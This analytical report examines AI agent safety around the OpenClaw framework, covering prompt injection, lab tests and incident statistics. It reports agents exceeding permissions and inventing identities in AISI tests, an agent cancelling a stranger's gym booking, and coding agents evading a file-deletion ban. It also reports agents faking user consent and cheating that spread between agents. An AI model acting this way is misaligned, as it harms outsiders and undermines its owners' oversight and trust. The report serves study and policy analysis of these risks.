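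All these defenses work by giving the model more text to read. Wang and colleagues did not test limits enforced by separate software, such as a payment credential that cannot issue refunds. A tampered agent with such a credential might still attempt a refund, but Stripe would reject it. So the results don't show that strict permissions would fail, and they give owners and maintainers a reason to rely on permissions more than on warnings.

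Ying and colleagues reach a similar view by argument. Like Shapira and colleagues, they regard prompt injection as a consequence of how language models work. They propose several layers of protection, one of which compares the model's description of its actions with what the computer does. For example, if an agent that is supposed to be summarizing a file opens a network connection, the software would stop it. The proposal is a blueprint, so it provides no evidence yet of how many attacks such a system would stop or how often it would interrupt harmless work.

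They also describe a more ordinary flaw: OpenClaw trusted connections from the owner's own computer too much. An owner who clicked on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the agent. A software update can remove this kind of error, so the developers are responsible for fixing it and owners for installing the update. Counting it with prompt injection as proof that agents can't be made safe would be misleading.

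Models newer than those in the OpenClaw study have shown another kind of failure. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the institute ran a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and counted 19 unauthorized actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6-Sol. In the worst incident, the one Moody describes, an agent invented identities. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and no real-world harm followed.

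An agent could take several unauthorized actions in one run, so these numbers are not a failure rate. Without the number of runs for each model, they also don't show that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than GPT-5.6-Sol. The scenario was about hacking, which makes aggressive behavior more likely than a request to tidy a calendar would.

These agents went beyond their permissions while pursuing the task they had been given. No impostor had tricked them, so a better identity check would not have stopped them. The institute set the scenario, opened the internet connection and was responsible for supervising the test. The providers trained the models, and they are the ones who can change this tendency for every customer. Anthropic said it would investigate together with the institute.

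Testers could find out whether better models remove the failures by running each new model through the same set-up. The attackers would have to be free to change their approach, as Negev Taglicht did in case 10 when Ash refused. A fixed list of old attacks may stop working only because the provider has trained the next model to recognize them. If the success rate of persistent attackers approached zero, "Agents of Chaos" would look too pessimistic in describing prompt injection as fundamental. If the rate leveled off well above zero, an owner could not reasonably wait for a better model to solve the problem.

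### Harm to outsiders in ordinary use

The best-known case of an ordinary OpenClaw user's agent harming a stranger involves a gym booking in Australia. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) retells it from a report by the broadcaster ABC. A man named Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked his Claude-based agent to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed.

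Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third. It told him what it had done, but when he asked it to undo the change, it said it could not put the other person back.

This is one user's account of a small loss, but it is useful because it lacks many of the complications in the OpenClaw study. Andrew owned the agent and was the only person giving it instructions, nobody impersonated him, and the person who lost a place had no connection with the agent. Steinberger's rule of one trusted person per agent would not have prevented the loss.

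It is less clear that Andrew was at fault. He asked whether the agent could move him up, and a human assistant would probably have taken this as a request to call the gym. But he had already seen the agent get around the booking limit, which gave him some warning. The gym's software supplier may also be at fault, although it had no part in running the agent. According to Sharma, the booking system apparently never checked whether the person canceling a reservation had made it. A dishonest customer could have exploited the same flaw, but most customers would never have looked for it.

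The agent told Andrew what had happened, so better tracing would have added little for him. The person who lost the place got no such report. Requiring approval before the cancellation would have helped more, and so would a way to reverse it. Alan Chan and colleagues include a way to reverse actions in the infrastructure they propose for agents.

The security company Aikido Security later built a similar booking system and tested Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that the agent got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs and canceled another member's confirmed booking in two. In one run, it wrote that it regretted the cancellation. Two cancellations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 percent, and the company built the flaws into the system on purpose. The test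 still makes it harder to dismiss Andrew's experience as a freak accident, and it gives the provider and the maintainers notice of a problem they could try to correct.

Larger harm to outsiders has come mostly from companies' tests. Sharma writes that in one of the intrusions Anthropic disclosed in the summer, a Claude model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran before someone removed it. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in a test. The incident supports Nageswaran's concern about people who have no say, however courts settle the legal dispute over these intrusions. It doesn't show how often personal agents cause such harm.

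The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of AI systems that ignore instructions, deceive users or get around safeguards. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in 2026 up to that point. The observatory gave these figures to The Guardian. Most of the incidents did no significant harm, though the researchers said that a growing share involved more serious deception.

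*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an earlier version of the method. The think tank's researchers searched the social network X for posts that contained a screenshot of, or a link to, a conversation with an AI system. They scored the posts on a nine-point scale, kept those with at least five points and removed duplicates. They identified 698 incidents from 183,420 transcripts shared between October 2025 and March 2026.

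Dividing 698 by 183,420 does not give a failure rate. The researchers searched for words connected with AI and misconduct, so the transcripts are not a sample of ordinary conversations. People also rarely post about an agent that did what they asked, and many incidents never reach X because the user did not notice them or did not want to publicize them.

The trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest doesn't easily explain the whole increase. But the number of people using agents may have grown too, and if it grew as fast as the incidents, each task was no riskier than before. News of the Hugging Face break-in in July may also have contributed to that month's jump by encouraging people to post about their own agents.

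The count also mixes different kinds of events. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include both open disobedience and hidden deception, and give the example of coding agents that got around a ban on deleting files and destroyed important ones. There, the user suffers the loss. Because the total combines such cases with harm to strangers, it cannot show how often people like the gym member are harmed.

The News International describes reports of agents that allegedly copied their users' writing style to give themselves consent. If this is accurate, an approval that arrives as ordinary text in a conversation is weak evidence that the user gave it. The proposals for human approval would then need the approval to come through a channel that the agent cannot write to, which IMDA also recommends for the stop control.

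*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from all kinds of AI, added 148 incidents from May to July. The observatory recorded about twice as many in July alone, although it covers a narrower subject. The database relies heavily on news reports, and few journalists would write about an agent that ignored an instruction and deleted a folder. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common harm is.

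*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, considers the observatory's approach useful but limited. Independent groups can use it without the cooperation of AI companies, but only the companies know how many tasks agents perform. If providers and hosting companies published that number, together with the incidents they find in their own records and who was harmed in each, researchers could calculate the rate of harm to outsiders per million tasks. The observatory has asked companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. It also wants governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily when severe incidents occur, a narrower restraint than the one Nageswaran proposes.

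Insurance prices and Nageswaran's argument for waiting both depend on this rate. The incident reports so far support the claim that agents sometimes overstep their instructions in ordinary use, but provide little evidence that severe harm to strangers is common.

### Spread from one agent to another

In the OpenClaw study, Ash once passed Jarvis a document containing planted instructions, and a warning from Doug once made Mira more cautious. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* lists contamination between users and between conversations among the software's main risks. It says contamination between conversations can occur through conditions such as shared stored information or weak separation. Owners and framework developers can change both conditions, so the risk does not depend on the model alone.

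Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Researchers could measure the danger that worries Nageswaran by planting a harmless instruction in one OpenClaw agent and counting how many agents with other owners followed it. Like a disease, the instruction could keep spreading only if each affected agent passed it to more than one other agent on average. Pairing codes, separate installations and approval before an agent writes to strangers should all lower that average, so the experiment would also show how much owners and framework developers can do to stop the spread.
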